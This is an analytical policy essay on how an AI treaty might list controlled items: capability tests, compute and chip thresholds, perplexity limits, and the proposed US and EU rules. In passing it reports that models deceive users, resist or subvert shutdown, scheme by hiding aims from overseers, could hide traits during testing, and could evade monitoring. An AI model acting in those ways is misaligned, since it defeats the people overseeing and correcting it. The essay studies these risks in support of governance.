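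Suppose that a schedule covers any model able to break into at least half of 100 test networks. One laboratory gives the model a single attempt at each network, and it gets into 30. Another laboratory allows ten attempts. If the model had a 30 per cent chance on every attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten would be:

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

The model would then get into about 97 networks. The real figure would be lower, because a model that lacks the knowledge to break into a network will probably keep failing at it, but it could easily exceed 50. The two laboratories would disagree about whether the schedule covers the model, even though neither had made a mistake.

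The drafters could settle this by fixing the number of attempts, the time allowed and the software tools the model may use. Developers would then know exactly which test their model had to fail to avoid the controls. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds a similar trade-off in the conditions for relaxing an AI agreement. A condition that people can check without dispute usually reflects the real level of risk less accurately. Finke also expects companies with money at stake to work on satisfying the condition as written, whether or not that serves its purpose.

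### Training methods and research areas

A schedule of training methods could apply before a system exists. One candidate is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it when it succeeds at a task. Developers have used it to make models better at mathematics, programming and long projects, but engineers also use it to teach robots to walk. An inspector with access to the code could therefore confirm that a team was using reinforcement learning and still know little about how dangerous the system might be.

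For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the draft by Scher and colleagues permits only techniques on an approved list. A new technique is therefore banned until somebody approves it, whereas an ordinary schedule wouldn't cover it until somebody added it. This resembles the default in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder has a permitted purpose.

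An approved list would also avoid publicizing dangerous techniques. Western governments hesitated to schedule the Novichoks partly because an entry would draw attention to them. If a government found a dangerous new way to train AI, it could leave the technique off the list without telling anyone that it existed.

The drawback is that people with harmless ideas have to wait for permission. A hospital's engineers might find a way to train a diagnostic model on half as many patient records, which would be good for privacy and probably for accuracy. If the training run were large enough to need monitoring, they could not use the method until officials had studied it. The officials would have to judge whether the method could also speed up work on superintelligence, and methods that make training more efficient often could. The list also has no effect on training runs below 10²² operations.

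Scher and colleagues would separately restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or makes their agreement harder to verify. They describe these restrictions as narrowly targeted and would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Of the items that could be listed, research areas are the hardest to define consistently. A company trying to build a more capable system and one trying to reduce its electricity bill could publish the same mathematics for cutting the cost of training.

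A list of research subjects could serve a more modest purpose, identifying work to be declared rather than banned. Under the chairman's proposal for the failed protocol to the biological convention, governments would have declared their larger biodefence laboratories working on topics such as virulence, and the work would have stayed lawful. An AI agreement could similarly ask companies to declare teams that work on automating AI research.

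### Hardware

AI chips are much more like chemicals. They have part numbers, only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and two inspectors who count the chips in a room should reach the same total. The draft by Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone from keeping more computing power than 16 H100s provide outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

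Hardware is a poor candidate for strict control because AI chips have many civil uses, and almost every use is lawful. A schedule of chips would therefore resemble Schedule 3 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers chemicals such as phosgene that industry may use in bulk. Inspectors could use the presence of chips to decide where to look, but they could not determine from it what the owner was training.

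### The six traits in the American bill

The Casar-Sanders bill contains the nearest thing to an AI schedule now before a legislature. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. "Precursor" here means a warning trait, not a chemical ingredient. Reason and Roll Call between them describe five of the traits:

- Automating AI research and development, or greatly accelerating it.
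- Getting round restrictions to hack into computers.
- Giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which means helping people do better than they could without the system.
- Deceiving humans.
- Modifying its own functions.

The sixth may concern shutdown. In their summary, written before the bill was introduced, Sanders and Casar give subverting shutdown commands as an example of a dangerous capability.

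According to Reason, nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any of the six, and using it only inside a company counts as deploying it. The chemical schedules are far milder, since most entries lead to paperwork and inspections.

Reason objects that this would outlaw the leading laboratories' current systems. Its best evidence is a September press release in which the sponsors said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list. Reason also cites METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. It is debatable whether doubling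 the pace "greatly" accelerates research, but Reason notes that the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

The objection also applies to other traits. Scher and colleagues, who want a stricter regime than most of the bill's critics do, wrote in 2025 that current models tend to lie to their users despite their developers' efforts. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that it was treating its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry under its own safety policy. It had no definite evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm, but it added safeguards as a precaution. A prosecutor might have trouble proving uplift on that basis, but a company's lawyer would not want to rely on that difficulty.

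The sponsors present these abilities as reasons to pass the bill. Sanders told reporters it would be irresponsible to let companies make their products even more advanced when their leaders admit they are losing control. In *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, he describes the danger as a system that could act independently of human control. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems.

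These positions are compatible. The sponsors may want to outlaw the strongest systems now in use while leaving weaker ones alone. But Sanders argued for halting further development, which is a smaller step than banning what already exists. The word "possess" makes the difference larger, because if a model that anyone can download turned out to be good at deceiving people, the ban could apply to a student with a copy on a laptop as well as the company that made it.

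The list also mixes different kinds of danger. Deception and self-modification could help a system escape control, and automated research could lead to a more capable successor. Helping terrorists design a weapon is also a serious danger, but it is hard to see how that ability leads to superintelligence. If a court read the six traits only as examples of what "could lead to" superintelligence, better memory or longer planning might count as well.

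Some of the sponsors' other material suggests a less strict use of the same list. According to Stan, the bill's section-by-section summary treats a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. The sponsors' earlier summary would have the new department monitor advanced systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise their removal. That plan depends on companies reporting what they find, but without legal protection, a company that reported a banned trait would be confessing to a serious crime.

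Senator Hawley's bill avoids this problem. It also lists worrying behaviour, such as scheming, in which a system hides its aims or abilities from the people in charge of it. But according to LegisLetter, a federal testing programme would look for this behaviour, and the behaviour would not make the system illegal.

### The European Union's adjustable criteria

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses a list to trigger extra duties for developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", where "general-purpose" means able to do many tasks. The law presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and may argue that its model is an exception.

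The Commission can also add a smaller model based on the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, test results, the model's level of autonomy and the number of people who use it. Developers can still sell listed models, but they have to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The Act lets the Commission change both the threshold and the Annex XIII criteria through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the national governments object within three months, or six if they extend the deadline. The Act also bans some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, but adding a ban requires the full legislative process rather than a delegated act. The European legislators were evidently willing to let officials adjust a list that leads to testing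 and reports, but not one that makes a product illegal.

One of the European criteria for supervising a model more closely is a large number of users, because a fault in the model could affect all of them. The chemical convention, by contrast, usually treats a chemical more lightly if industry uses it in bulk, so that inspections do not disrupt ordinary trade.

### An illustrative AI schedule

The OPCW's guidelines for scheduling chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention could help test how much a list of AI items could cover. For Schedule 1, members consider whether a chemical has a history as a weapon, whether its properties make it a high risk, whether it is close in structure to a listed chemical or one production step away from one, and whether it has little or no permitted use. For Schedules 2 and 3, they consider lesser risks, the chemical's importance in making more dangerous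 ones, and whether industry produces it in large quantities.

The table below applies those guidelines to AI. It is purely an illustration, and no government has proposed it.

| Possible entry | Schedule | Chemical guideline it follows | Could drafters fill it in now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | 1 | High risk from its own properties | In words only, since no safe test exists |
| The last step before superintelligence | 1 | One stage away from a listed item | No, because nobody knows what that step is |
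| Systems deliberately trained to resist shutdown | 1 | Little or no permitted use | Yes, using training records |
| Models derived from a listed model | 1 | Structure close to a listed item | Partly: altered copies are easier to trace than distilled models |
| Systems that automate AI research | 2 | Importance in making a listed item | Partly, if everyone accepts one test |
| Systems that break into secure networks unaided | 2 | Significant risk from its own properties | Partly, if everyone accepts one test |
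| Training runs above a set size | 3 | Importance in making a listed item, with wide commercial use | Yes |
| Large groups of AI chips | 3 | Importance in making a listed item, with wide commercial use | Yes |

The Chemical Weapons Convention's drafters could easily name the items at the top of their list, such as sarin and mustard gas, but had to think harder about which industrial chemicals to include below them. An AI schedule would have its clearest entries at the bottom, and two of the four entries at the top would contain nothing an inspector could use.

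The exception is a system deliberately trained to resist shutdown. It has almost no commercial value, and the instructions and data used in training would show its makers' intent. Safety researchers sometimes train small models to misbehave in order to study the results. A schedule could permit this research, just as the chemical convention permits defence laboratories to make small amounts of nerve agent at approved sites.

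Schedule 2 poses a different problem, because one of its guidelines is that industry does not produce the chemical in large commercial quantities, and AI companies already sell coding and research agents widely. If drafters followed the guideline strictly, they would move the systems that automate AI research down to Schedule 3, which has the lightest rules, because those systems are so useful. Sarin's ability to kill has no value to a plastics factory, but the ability that makes an AI system dangerous is often the one customers pay for, so drafters cannot use civil value to separate the worst items from the rest.

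Quantity limits don't transfer well to AI either. The chemical convention can exempt a laboratory that makes under 100 grams of a Schedule 1 chemical a year, because 100 grams can do only limited harm. The owner of one copy of a model can make a thousand more in an afternoon. An AI schedule could instead limit how many copies run at once, but that number depends on the number of chips, so the entry would be another rule about hardware.

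The guideline about related structures also works less well for AI. Chemists can often predict that a chemical similar in structure to a nerve agent will also be a nerve agent. But two AI models with the same basic design can have very different abilities if one had far more training or better data.

### How quickly could the list change?

The only revision of the chemical schedules so far took 600 days from the first proposal to the date it took effect.

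Finke puts the best American models about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. If a government proposed a new entry on the day a leading American company first achieved some capability, and the procedure took 600 days, or nearly 20 months, Chinese developers could have the same capability about a year before the entry took effect. If METR's estimate of faster improvement holds, a procedure of that length would fall further behind each year.

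An AI entry can also go out of date even if nobody evades it. A gram of sarin is as poisonous now as it was in 1993, but Scher and colleagues point out that models trained with the same amount of computing become more capable over time, because developers find better methods and data. A computing threshold that was cautious when the drafters chose it may therefore be dangerously high five years later.

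For these reasons, Scher and colleagues want thresholds that the coalition can change after the agreement takes effect, and they deliberately limit how many governments must consent. The United States and China, the executive council's only initial members, could agree on a change in days, which a body of 193 members is unlikely to do. But if they disagreed, neither could outvote the other, whereas members of the chemical convention can settle a disputed change with a two-thirds majority. Other countries would also have to accept a list they had little part in writing.

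A list written into an American statute would be slower to correct, because Congress would normally have to pass another law. The Commission's method falls between these extremes. Once the Commission had a change ready, the objection period would add three to six months, which is shorter than the gap between American and Chinese models.

Removing an item would be as contentious as adding one. Finke expects some companies to press for looser limits before it is safe, and notes that others might spend money to keep an agreement in force after the danger had passed. A company with a licence could benefit from rules that kept its competitors out. Finke recommends that the signatories set up a new organisation at the start to specify the conditions for relaxing the limits after a fixed period. That would give officials time to learn, but leave developers uncertain about the rules they would eventually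 face.

### What can go wrong with a list

People may come to treat a list as the whole ban, whatever the law says. That would matter less under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because its general-purpose criterion also covers unlisted weapons such as the chlorine used at Douma. The general definitions of superintelligence are much harder to apply. If a company showed that its new system had none of the listed traits, an official would have trouble arguing that it was forbidden anyway.

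People can also use a list to find its gaps. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia responded by legally selling chips for the Chinese market, including the H800, that exchanged data slowly enough to fall outside the rule. The United States tightened the rule a year later, but DeepSeek already had H800s and used them to train the model on which R1 was built.

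American gun makers did much the same with the 1994 ban on assault weapons, which combined a list of named guns with a list of features. A rifle with a detachable magazine fell under the ban if it had at least two features such as a bayonet mount or a folding stock. Manufacturers removed features until only one was left and went on selling very similar rifles. The Casar-Sanders bill would be harder to evade in this way because one trait is enough for it to apply. But AI developers, unlike gun makers, can train a model not to display a trait during testing.

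An old list may also direct attention to the wrong technology. In early 2024, most proposals focused on the amount of computing used to train a model. That September OpenAI released o1, which performed much better on hard problems when it had more computing time to work out each answer. A schedule written that spring might have omitted the computing that a finished model uses. A list of approved methods could instead keep engineers using outdated ones until officials updated it, even if newer methods were safer.

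### A ban or a trigger?

Most of these faults are much easier to tolerate in a list that leads to an inspection than in one that leads to a prison sentence. Suppose that 1,000 AI projects are under way and five are dangerous. A test for listed traits finds four of the five, but also wrongly picks out one in ten of the others:

995 × 0.10 ≈ 100 harmless projects

If the list triggers inspections, inspectors visit about 104 projects and most of the developers lose a few days. Using the list as the ban itself would make the harmless work of about 100 teams a crime. The list misses one dangerous project either way, so inspectors would still need a broader rule that let them investigate it on other evidence.

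A trigger can also be deliberately broad. The drafters of the American bill could keep all six traits, including those that current systems already show, if a trait required the developer to report the system and let officials examine it. Companies would then have a reason to look for the traits. Under the ban as Reason describes it, they would be safer not knowing. However, the law also punishes recklessness, so deliberate ignorance might not protect them for long.

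Supporters of an outright ban could fairly reply that inspection is weak protection against a system that might be able to defeat the inspectors. Trait tests also come late, because a developer must train at least part of a system before anyone can test it. That is a good reason to base the earliest triggers on chips and planned training runs, which officials can examine before the system exists. It is a weaker reason to criminalize every trait, because a criminal charge would come even later than the test.

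A few entries could still serve as outright bans. Besides triggering inspections, Schedule 1 of the chemical convention caps the amount a country may hold and forbids ordinary industrial use. Systems deliberately trained to resist shutdown could go into a similar category, with an exemption for approved safety research, because hardly anyone would lose a useful product. Adding the ability to automate AI research would require governments to take away tools that AI companies use every day. Some supporters of a ban are prepared to do that, but they would need to defend it as a policy in its own right, not as a consequence of an entry on a list.

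## Does AI have an equivalent of fissile material?

Chips and training runs are the entries in an AI schedule that inspectors could use most easily. Both are inputs, like the plutonium and enriched uranium that the nuclear regime relies on tracking. If AI had an equivalent ingredient, a treaty could control that ingredient without defining superintelligence.

Fissile material, meaning material that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb, has four properties that make it a good place for a legal line:

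- No nuclear weapon works without it.
- It is hard to make. A government needs an enrichment plant, or a reactor and a plant to process its fuel, and these take years to build.
- Inspectors can weigh it, measure its composition with instruments and check the result against the owner's accounts.
- Its physics does not change. A kilogram of uranium-235 has the same nuclear properties today as in 1957, when the IAEA opened.

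People have suggested four candidates for an AI equivalent: chips, training compute, data and a model's weights (the internal numbers that training sets).

| Candidate | Does every system need it? | Is it hard to make? | Can inspectors measure it? | Does its significance stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Nearly: ordinary processors are far too slow | Yes: very few companies can make the best ones | Mostly: easy to count, harder to find | No: developers learn to do more with each chip |
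| Training compute | Yes, but nobody knows how much is dangerous | Partly: large runs are expensive, but companies can rent the chips | Partly: inspectors need records or access during the run | No: the same amount produces better models over time |
| Model weights | Yes, with current methods | Only the first copy | A file, yes; the number of copies, no | Partly: the file is fixed, but new software can get more out of it |
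| Training data | Yes, but one source can replace another | Mostly not: much of it is public | Poorly: volume is easy to count, quality is not | No: models now help to write it |

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to fissile material. In one respect they are easier to control than uranium, because fewer producers are involved. Many countries mine uranium and more than a dozen have enriched it, while a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. But chips are harder to track, because they give off no radiation and companies had already sold millions of them by 2025 without any treaty requiring a register.

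Unlike uranium, a chip also does not end up in the product. A chip that has trained a forbidden model can later be used to recommend films, and nothing in the silicon shows its earlier use. It is therefore more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, than like uranium. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran to 5,060 working centrifuges of an old type at its main enrichment plant and restricted research on better ones.

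Training compute measures the work that chips do. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so inspectors who arrive late can still find it, but a finished training run leaves only a model and whatever records the developer kept. A treaty would also need to define the unit of compute carefully. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers. Developers now mostly train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster, so a lawyer could argue that most modern training does not count.

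Weights are easier to copy than any material. DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion weights take up about 700 gigabytes at one byte each and fit on a single hard drive. Weights are also the finished product, so guarding them is more like protecting a bomb from thieves than accounting for the material that goes into one. Training data is the weakest candidate, since developers get much of it from the public internet.

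### What could sixteen chips do?

The two best candidates are the computation used in training and the chips that perform it, and the draft by Scher and colleagues restricts both. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires monitoring of those above 10²². It also requires groups of more than 16 H100 chips to stay at monitored sites. The draft measures computing power in "H100-equivalents", so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

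An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they average half that speed, the same rate of use that Scher and colleagues assume when they estimate training costs. Sixteen of them would perform:

16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second

The time they need to reach each threshold is:

10²⁴ ÷ (7.9 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.26 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years

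10²² ÷ (7.9 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.26 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 15 days

With 8-bit numbers the chips would run about twice as fast, which would cut these times to two years and one week.

The 16-chip rule protects the ban fairly well. Someone who stays within it would have to run the same job for years to exceed the upper limit, and by then better models would probably be available to download. To finish in three months, they would need about 260 chips, costing some $8 million at 2025 prices. A medium-sized company could afford that, but it would have to buy the chips from a seller who reports to the coalition.

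The rule is much less effective at enforcing the lower threshold. The owner of 16 chips could pass 10²² operations about 25 times a year without an inspector on site, and a single H100 would reach it in about eight months. No practical limit on chips could prevent this, because the limit would have to be less than one chip. For small clusters, the reporting of runs above 10²² operations would depend on honesty, whistleblowers and luck. Scher and colleagues would probably accept this, since they consider runs of this size much less dangerous.

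A developer might also split a large run among several small sites. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on groups of eight H100s spread over three continents. The training took about 6 × 10²² operations by the usual rule of thumb. That is well inside the range that the draft would monitor, but no group of chips was large enough to need a monitored site. Sending data between distant sites slows training, but seventeen groups of 16 chips could reach 10²⁴ operations in about three months if the delays were small.

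At the same rate of use, a large data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in under six hours. The IAEA can plan its visits around the weeks or months a country would need to turn civil material into weapon parts, but a monthly visit to this data centre would be useless. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous physical access at first, and hope engineers can later build tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips.

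They do not claim that danger begins at 10²⁴. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, a model that anyone can download, took about five times as much compute to train. Miotti's treaty draft, written at the AI company Conjecture, also set its ban at 10²⁴, with regulation starting at 10²¹. Miotti expected dangerous systems to need less compute over time, so the draft described its thresholds as imperfect and provided for a conference at least once a year to review them.

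### What a fixed threshold permits after three years

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, for example by cleaning the data or changing how a model processes text. Epoch AI calls this a gain in "software efficiency" and tries to separate it statistically from gains from larger training runs.

One widely used estimate comes from a study that researchers at Epoch AI and MIT published in 2024. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, a fixed threshold would permit much more after 36 months:

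2^(36 ÷ 8) ≈ 23

10²⁴ × 23 = 2.3 × 10²⁵

A model trained at the legal limit in the third year would match one that takes 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations with the methods available at the start, more than twice the 10²⁵ threshold in both the EU's AI Act and the American bill. This estimate is uncertain. The computation needed to reach a given level of performance plausibly halves every 5 to 14 months, so better methods could reduce it by a factor of anywhere from about 6 to 150.

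The margin in the 16-chip rule would shrink too. Abilities that take 10²⁴ operations to reach today would take only about 4.4 × 10²² after three years. Sixteen chips could do that in 65 days, down from four years, without breaking the upper limit or moving to a monitored site. The coalition would have to lower both its compute thresholds and its limit on chips, and some owners would then have to hand over hardware they had bought lawfully.

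This drift is one reason Scher and colleagues would also restrict research. If those restrictions worked, the halving would slow or stop. Finke likewise assumes that a limit on compute alone will not pause AI, because data and algorithms would still improve.

The drift may be slower for small training runs. A 2025 study led by Hans Gundlach of MIT found that many of the gains since 2012 helped large models much more than small ones. A strict limit would keep developers below the sizes where those gains are largest. This is a reason to set the first threshold low, though even a low threshold would not be permanent.

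A regulator who relied only on the compute threshold already used in US rules could have missed some of the world's most capable AI systems. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations, a figure that no known model had reached. California's law on frontier AI now uses the same number. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic revealed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run, often far less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported this in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curves, exposing three generations of powerful internal models").

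### METR's evidence of faster gains

The eight-month figure comes from a period that ended in 2023, and progress may have sped up since. In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements of how well 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The measure is called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, and lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

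A developer can lower the loss with a larger training run, better data or better methods, and the graph does not separate these, so it does not show that algorithms are improving seven times as fast. Drafters still cannot safely assume that the old rate holds. If the halving time fell to four months, the factor after three years would be 2⁹, or 512, and 16 chips could match today's forbidden run in under three days.

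gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem, around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a large stock of unused computing power almost at once. On this view the graph shows a company catching up, and the steep part will not last. gw does not claim to have proved this, but thinks that METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

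The data may also be misleading. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and that OpenAI acknowledges testing the models on a small amount of text. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve. The Swedish news site Techkoll reported that two broader indices of capability do not show the same sudden change (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026, "METR suggests an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures"). METR tentatively attributes the gap to differences in how much models benefit from writing longer answers.

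By comparison, the 20 per cent line for uranium looks very stable. Scientists still argue about whether the line is in the right place, but uranium enriched to 19.75 per cent is no better for weapons now than it was in 1954. If the critics are right, the material was always more dangerous than the rules implied.

Uranium has become easier to enrich because centrifuges use roughly a fiftieth of the electricity that the early American enrichment plants needed. Better engineering can also reduce the amount of uranium a weapon needs, but physics sets a minimum. Nobody has found a comparable minimum for the compute that a superintelligent system would need. The IAEA can therefore leave its figures unchanged for decades without their error growing much, but if an AI agency did the same, its figures would become less accurate every year.

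### Perplexity as a limit

One way around the drift is to measure what training produces instead of what goes into it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed this on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post containing the data METR analysed. It suggests that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, backed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and pointed to perplexity as a way to measure progress.

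To calculate perplexity, a tester shows a model some text that it did not see in training and records the probability it gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

log-perplexity = −average of ln(p)

A model that gave every correct piece a 50 per cent probability would score 0.69. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's scores as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, they correspond to typical probabilities of about 37, 40 and 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability is around 50 per cent.

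The main advantage for a treaty is that better algorithms do not weaken the limit. A model that reaches 0.76 with a tenth of the compute still scores 0.76. A METR researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes thinks perplexity is a better guide than compute because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Engineers can also track the score during training, so an inspector could stop a run before it crossed the limit.

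The disadvantage is that nobody can tell from a model's score alone what it will be able to do. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. A government would still have to choose a limit, and if it chose 0.80, it would not know whether catastrophic abilities would appear at 0.81.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool, published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw three problems with using loss as a limit.

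One problem with using loss as the measure is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports Kaplan's figures from Anthropic's internal index of capability in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes a 'speed limit sign' for AI, and Anthropic responds"). OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 127, GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that o3's loss was about the same as GPT-4o's. A limit set between the two levels of loss would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5, which scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and allowed o3, which scored 22 points higher.

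Kaplan also thinks that companies could cheat easily, because a limit on perplexity would reward developers for making their models seem less capable than they are. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), an assessment by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, gives the example of a model trained never to produce the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any test text containing a Z, although it could still do nearly everything else. Auditors would spot that trick, but some changes are ambiguous. A company might train its model to predict several words at once, which could have an honest purpose and still make the scores hard to compare.

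The third objection is that a limit applied only to pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce systems that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

Pachocki did not propose a law based on perplexity alone, to which these would be strong objections. The original post mentions other measurements and acknowledges that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining. Kaplan also wants to track loss, along with finished models' overall ability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Measuring overall ability and the ability to evade monitoring would bring back the testing problems that make capability definitions hard to apply.

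Larsen and colleagues support even a simple perplexity limit, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance, which Pachocki's post does not provide for. They worry more that companies could keep inventing better training methods and hold them unused until the limit rose or somebody broke it. A thief could also pass those methods to a rival. They would therefore also restrict research on pretraining algorithms.

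*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), an education technologist's commentary on the OpenAI statement of the same name, dismisses the plan as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is harsh, but the companies would set their own limits and could change them. A treaty would also need a test that every country could use. OpenAI measured its models on its private code, which it is unlikely to share with Chinese inspectors.

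### The argument over the nuclear comparison

Critics of the nuclear comparison often begin by objecting that compute is a poor measure of danger. Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. For example, a small model trained on the right data might be dangerous, while a large weather model is harmless. Plutonium also has lawful uses, but it is widely accepted that all of it needs guarding.

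In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue more broadly that governments could not enforce limits on the spread of AI, because so many people know how to build it and the cost of reaching a given ability keeps falling. They also fear that trying would concentrate AI in a few companies and leave society more fragile. Nuclear controls can work even though the physics is widely known, because building a bomb still requires fissile material. In AI, the controlled ingredient would be computing power, and developers need less of it as knowledge improves.

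The case for compute controls does not require chips to behave exactly like uranium. In a 2024 paper on governing AI through computing power, Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that compute is easier to detect, withhold and count than data or algorithms, and that few companies can supply the chips. Most of the critics' points leave this argument intact because it compares compute with the other ingredients of AI. If governments want to control one of those ingredients, chips are the best one available. Mauricio Baker concluded in a 2023 study of nuclear verification that, with enough preparation, governments could make the problems of checking an AI treaty no greater than those they had managed in nuclear arms control.

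Nuclear controls also depend on more than tracking material. Accounts of declared material did not reveal Iran's secret nuclear work. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that an exiled opposition group exposed the work in 2002, after which IAEA inspectors went in and found violations. The IAEA cannot punish anyone itself and has to report to the UN Security Council. Wasil and colleagues still consider strong inspection powers essential, and stress that an AI agreement would also need the technical expertise to adapt to rapid change.

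The two sides disagree most about how long the hardware will matter. If a dangerous system needs thousands of specialised chips, inspectors can look for something large and expensive that uses a lot of electricity. But better methods could reduce the requirement to a few dozen chips, which would fit in a garage. Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but that new methods could weaken it. They also warn that the longer governments wait, the more likely it is that chips will spread and that more companies will learn to make them.
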